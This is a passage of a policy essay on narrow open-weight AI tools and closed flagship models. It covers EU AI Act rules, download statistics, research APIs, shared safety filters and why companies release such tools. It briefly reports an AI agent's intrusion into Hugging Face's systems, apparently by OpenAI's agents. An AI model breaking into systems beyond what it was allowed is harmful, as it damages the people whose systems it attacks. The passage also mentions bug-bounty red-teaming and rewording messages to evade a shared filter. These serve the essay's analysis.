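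Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has a free and open-source licence, only the copyright policy and the training data summary are required. The guidelines disqualify licences that allow only non-commercial use or impose extra conditions above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because of their threshold of 700 million monthly users.

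This approach works rather well for the hard case, a narrow tool made from a flagship model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk even if the model has an open licence. If OpenAI published a narrow tool made from a flagship above that threshold, the tool would count as part of the flagship's lifecycle, so the duty would cover it too.

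The 10²³ threshold appears unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown still cited it on 30 July 2026, after the EU had amended other parts of the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules for general-purpose models. Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but gpt-oss missed the 2025 cutoff by three days. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

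The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses, including law enforcement, employment and biometrics, to 2 December 2027. Those rules depend on what a system is for, so they fit the employer scanning staff chats better than the rules on general-purpose models do. Neither set fits a specialised biology model well. The guidelines list a model of "physical systems" as an example outside the general-purpose category. AlphaFold 3 would presumably also fall outside it, however hazardous its predictions might be, because it can't generate language.

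## Which benefits of openness the narrow releases deliver

Most of the published tools add little risk, so even a small benefit would justify publishing them, and they do quite a lot of good. They give people who need a filter, a transcript or a search index most of what advocates of openness promise, but they offer almost nothing to people who want to study, change or compete with the developer's flagship model.

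The seven benefits in the table come from Kapoor and colleagues and from Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the 2023 paper, weighs three arguments for openness: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. The table's verdicts apply only to tools that anyone can download, so they exclude AlphaFold 3, GPT-6 Cyber and OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier.

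| Benefit | Within the tool's own task | For the flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Local use | fully | not at all |
| Permanence | fully, but with no promise of repairs | not at all |
| Adaptation | fully, where the licence allows it | not at all |
| Reproducible research | partly: others can repeat a measurement but not the training | not at all |
| Inspection | partly: weights, but seldom the training data | not at all |
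| Wider innovation | partly | barely |
| Less concentrated power | partly | barely |

### Using, changing and checking a tool

Local use is the clearest benefit, since a clinic can run Privacy Filter without sending its records to an outside company. Permanence is nearly as clear a benefit, because a developer can't withdraw published weights. People who rely on an open comment filter can keep running it even if its developer drops it. Users of Perspective didn't have that option when Google decided to shut down the hosted service. Permanence does worry people when the weights belong to a powerful general model.

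Permanent copies also keep their faults, but users of narrow tools have less reason to hold on to a faulty version. Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a general model often removes abilities, which gives people who want those abilities an incentive to keep the old version. A clinic gains nothing from a version of Whisper that invents sentences. It would probably install a repaired version, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

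People can adapt most of the tools freely. Users can adapt gpt-oss-safeguard just by writing a new policy, and outsiders have turned Whisper into models for Japanese and Malay. The main obstacles are legal, such as the terms that probably bar European companies from using Llama Guard 4. Kapoor and colleagues mention a less obvious drawback, which is that developers of open models generally don't get the user feedback and logs that a hosted service collects. They also note that users' changes go in many directions, so improvements don't build up in one place, as with the scattered fixes for Whisper's invented text. OpenAI can learn from its own products how Safety Reasoner fails, but it depends on outsiders to report the failures of gpt-oss-safeguard.

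The results for inspection are more mixed. Published weights let a researcher read a classifier's probabilities directly, which some measurements require. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that the area under the precision-recall curve cannot be calculated for a hosted service that returns only a verdict. Anyone can calculate it for Llama Guard or ShieldGemma because their weights are published.

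But researchers can't tell from the weights alone where a fault came from. To find out whether a model picked up a bias from its training data or made it worse, they need the data too. Outsiders also have to trust a developer's claim that it kept the test examples out of training, such as OpenAI's claim about Privacy Filter. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made WildGuard, also publishes training data, evaluations and copies of its models saved partway through training, so that others can reproduce its work. It calls weights "only one part" of open science (Ai2, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Meta publish much less with their tools.

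Reproducible research is also limited. Researchers outside Google can repeat a measurement made with a saved copy of ShieldGemma, but they cannot repeat the model's training.

### How much open-model use goes to small models

Small models account for most downloads of open models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) cites Hugging Face's summer report, which found that among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion weights had received 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion had received 1%.

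The most downloaded model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model that, like EmbeddingGemma, is narrow by design. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and found that it accounted for 9.1% of their downloads. Old tools also stay in use. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), none of the 25 most downloaded models in the summer report was published in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Users of such models evidently value a copy that stays the same.

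Size is only a rough guide to narrowness, though. EmbeddingGemma has fewer than 1 billion weights, but Privacy Filter and both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard have more, and some general chat models have fewer. The 83% therefore shows demand for small models, many of which do one job, but it doesn't measure the share of downloads that goes to narrow tools, let alone to tools from OpenAI or Google.

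Small models also lead in downloads partly because developers publish so many of them. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) cites a comparison that adjusts for this by including only the ten most popular models in each size group. Among those, the median model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Suppose a hospital group downloads Privacy Filter once and masks 10 million records with it, while a software company's automated tests download it 200 times a day and never mask a real record. After a month, the company has 6,000 downloads and the hospital group has one. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open language models, describes both undercounting and overcounting, and adds that some people get models from sites other than Hugging Face. It still found that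 the other available usage data show the same trends as Hugging Face's counts.

A model's measured popularity also depends on how downloads are counted. AI World reports that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 are very popular when each user counts only once per model. Download counts are also a poor measure of how much work a model does. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, and a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token does roughly 250 times as much computing per token. One downloaded copy on a company's servers may also serve millions of people.

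The download figures support the claim that small models meet a large and lasting demand, but they don't show that people could do without open general models.

### What only a general model's weights provide

Outsiders learn very little about a model from studying its filter. ROOST presented the release of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chance to study a core component of OpenAI's safety system, but researchers can't use it to learn how OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, reasons or why it gave a particular answer. Safety Reasoner, the stronger classifier that OpenAI uses itself, wouldn't show them this either.

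How much access a researcher needs depends on the research question. Seger and colleagues explain that someone measuring a model's behaviour can often manage with an API, because they only need to send prompts and read replies. Someone trying to change the model's values or habits usually has to fine-tune it. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, need nearly full access to the weights. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models, so open weights would help less than people hoped. That argument has probably weakened as the methods have improved.

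Interpretability researchers can use gpt-oss, Gemma or Kimi K3 instead of a flagship, and much of what they learn may apply to other models. But they can't be sure it applies to Astra, because OpenAI trained Astra differently and some behaviour may appear only in the most capable models.

Some work needs a general model that nobody else can stop from answering. In 2026, Hugging Face investigated an AI agent's intrusion into its systems (apparently the July break-in by OpenAI's agents). It tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to The AI Wire. It finished the job on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open general model. None of the narrow releases could have replaced GLM-5.2 here. A safety classifier might have labelled the code as malicious, but Hugging Face already knew that it was. OpenAI's security programmes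 are meant for this kind of work, though a company in an emergency may not have time to apply.

Filters and embedding models are also not enough to build rival products. A start-up can build a document search on EmbeddingGemma, but to sell an assistant that writes reports, it has to rent or download a general model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a technology company shouldn't hand its core abilities to a "black-box API" it can't control, as 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Delangue has an interest in saying this because his company hosts open models, but the retirement of text-embedding-004 shows the danger of depending on such an API.

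People who modify open models want general ones. By the summer of 2026, others had published 151,448 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Hugging Face's report, quoted by Constellation Research. A country that wants a public service in its own language can transcribe speeches with Whisper, but to draft letters or answer citizens' questions under its own rules, it also needs a general model that it can run and retrain.

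Narrow releases spread power within a task more than across the industry. Kapoor and colleagues warn that even open general models are unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and computing. A free filter does even less to reduce it, and a company that puts one in front of a hosted flagship model may strengthen that model's owner.

### Getting the benefits by other means

Seger and colleagues think some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and propose pursuing the aims of openness in other ways.

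A developer could let outsiders evaluate a closed model by offering a research API, which gives vetted researchers more freedom to fine-tune the model than ordinary customers have. It could also let some of those researchers download the weights. The developer could also release progressively larger versions through an API and watch how people misuse each one. If it has to add many safeguards between versions, that is a reason not to publish the weights, since people could remove those safeguards.

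A cheaper option is to pay members of the public who find safety failures. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 of API credit in prizes, and received more than 1,500 submissions. Few submissions revealed problems that OpenAI's own testers had missed, but they showed which attacks were most common.

Seger and colleagues' proposals for faster progress include plugins that connect a closed model to other software, downloads for developers whose identity and plans the company has checked, and large prizes for safety research. They also argue that people can benefit from a model without running it. A drug-discovery model could stay in a few controlled laboratories while the medicines reach anyone who needs them. AlphaFold 3 partly fits this example, although its terms don't require the resulting medicines to be affordable.

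To spread control, they suggest citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, elected oversight boards and government regulation. They reason that publishing weights gives influence mainly to people who can program and can pay for computing, while decisions about AI affect everyone.

Methods such as research APIs complement the narrow releases because their strengths are almost opposite. A research API could let outsiders study a flagship model, which no filter allows, so a developer that publishes Privacy Filter hasn't made its flagship easier to audit. But unlike a filter that users have downloaded, the API could be closed by the developer at short notice, and a hospital couldn't use it on confidential records without sending them outside the hospital.

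The main weakness of Seger and colleagues' approach is that the developer usually decides who gets access. It can choose friendly auditors or withhold the access a critical study would need. AlphaFold 3's first server frustrated outsiders by keeping them from testing the model on most new drugs. Seger and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that a body representing several interests should decide on access. They also want governments to consider compulsory audits for large and potentially dangerous models.

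Advocates of open general models reply that even a well-run approval system leaves the important choices to a few people. Kapoor and colleagues stress that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say. Outsiders with access to a research API can criticise those decisions, and with open weights they could also make different ones.

Supporters of open general models can also point out that a capability doesn't stay scarce for long just because one company withholds its weights. Hugging Face's autumn report found that on some tests, leading open models matched the scores of the best closed models two to five months later, and that they cost about a tenth as much in some uses, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

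This is a strong argument for publishing a general model that is no better than what people can already download. It is weaker for a flagship, because publication would give away those few months of lead, which defenders could use to repair software before attackers had the same tools. The short gap also means that others lose less from OpenAI's and Google's restraint. A company that needs an open general model can get a good one from another developer and put gpt-oss-safeguard in front of it, but only as long as Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and others keep publishing models.

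### Shared safety tools and whose rules they carry

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The two institutions had already coordinated an open letter in October 2023, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

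In their proceedings, François and colleagues make a practical case for publishing safety tools. A closed model usually comes with some filtering, but people who build on an open model have to assemble their own protection, often from tools that do the same job but don't work together. François and colleagues therefore call for shared safety infrastructure and content filters that can keep up with new risks. They also call for better protection for AI agents, a broader account of possible harms, and more say for the communities that AI affects.

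Closed-model developers have done the most about filters. gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST's free software meet the request for shared tools quite well, and Prompt Guard 2 addresses one threat to agents. Developers have responded less to the request for wider participation. The Convening's participants also wanted open tools largely so that people could use open general models more safely, not as a substitute for those models.

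Open tools can also protect users of closed models. PAPILLON, mentioned in the proceedings, uses a local model to rewrite a question so that a closed model can answer it without receiving the private details. Privacy Filter makes a simpler version of this possible.

A shared tool can also spread its maker's idea of harm. François and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists of AI risks probably overrepresent the views of AI developers, but they started from those lists because they weren't trying to write a new one. A small forum will probably do the same. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues more generally that when developers share neither data nor code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on their models.

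Llama Guard is the clearest case of a developer deciding what counts as harmful. Operators can edit its list of harm categories, but its training examples contain thousands of judgements by Meta's staff about what counts as criminal planning or hate. gpt-oss-safeguard gives users more of this power because they write the policy themselves. But where a policy is vague, the model's training is likely to determine how it fills the gaps, and many small companies will copy OpenAI's rules for teenagers. OpenAI invites people to translate and extend those rules, which helps, though a translated American rule about dating or alcohol may still not suit another country.

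Sharing a default filter also makes forums' failures more alike. Suppose 1,000 forums use unrelated filters that each miss 20% of violations. A spammer's message will get past about 200 of them. If all the forums use the same filter with the same policy and threshold, the message will get past either all of them or none. The average miss rate may still be 20%, but the spammer can keep rewording the message until it gets through everywhere.

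This hasn't happened with safety classifiers so far, because Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian, Shieldstral and others offer real alternatives. A small forum is usually better off with borrowed rules than with none. The risk would grow if one list became a legal or commercial standard that companies had to follow to show they were being responsible.

### Why companies give tools away

The programmer Joel Spolsky's 2002 explanation of corporate generosity, on his blog Joel on Software, fits several of these releases. He wrote that most companies that spend heavily on open-source software do so because it is good business. When the price of a product falls, demand rises for its complements, the products people use with it, such as ink with printers. A company can therefore profit by making the complements of its main product cheap or free. Spolsky's example, which Glasp quotes, was Netscape, which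 gave away its web browser to make money on servers.

Suppose a shop can spend $1,000 a month on a customer-service chatbot. Access to OpenAI's hosted model would cost $800 and another company's filter would cost $300, so the shop buys neither. If OpenAI publishes a filter that costs only $100 a month to run, the total falls to $900 and the shop buys access to the model. OpenAI then earns $800 a month from the model, though nothing from the filter.

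Chip companies follow the same logic more openly. NVIDIA and AMD each published more than 200 new open models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other American organisation. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face sees these models partly as a way to show what the companies' chips can do.

The theory also fits what closed-model developers keep closed. OpenAI published Whisper before it sold transcription, and the later transcription models it sells are closed. AlphaFold 3 is valuable to Isomorphic Labs' drug business, and drug companies can't have the weights. EmbeddingGemma fits the theory less well because it competes with an embedding service that Google sells. Google may expect most serious customers to pay for the better model, or it may care more about having good search on phones.

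Companies probably don't release these tools only because they complement their closed products. OpenAI told ROOST that safety tools should be available for everyone to study, modify and reuse, and the people who built gpt-oss-safeguard may well believe it. Publishing tools also helps a company recruit people who already know its software, and outsiders sometimes improve the product, as Distil-Whisper's developers did. Nobody outside these companies can say how much each reason mattered.

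Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that claims about "open" AI are often imprecise, borrow ideas from free software that don't fit, and draw attention away from how concentrated the industry is. They also argue that powerful companies use such claims to influence policy. In free software, a person with the source code and an ordinary computer can often rebuild the whole program. But someone with Whisper's weights can't rebuild Whisper, and someone with gpt-oss-safeguard is no closer to being able to train a flagship model.

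The charge applies to narrow releases if a company presents them as evidence that it is open in general. OpenAI and Google both signed July's letter supporting open weights while keeping their flagship models closed. A lawmaker who wants to know whether AI is becoming less concentrated should give these companies little credit for publishing filters and look instead at who owns the chips, the data and the strongest models.

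A tool's usefulness doesn't depend on why its maker released it. Privacy Filter hides the same names whether OpenAI published it out of concern for privacy or to make people more comfortable with ChatGPT. Its Apache licence gives a competitor the same rights as a charity, and OpenAI can't take the weights back if its plans change.

A developer's motives matter more to users who will need the next version than to those who only need the current one. A company that gives away a complement has a reason to maintain it only while it helps to sell something. Meta's interest in Llama Guard was probably strongest when the company was promoting Llama, and Llama Guard 4 still has no apparent successor. A clinic can safely use today's Privacy Filter without trusting OpenAI's intentions, but it shouldn't count on OpenAI to release a better version.
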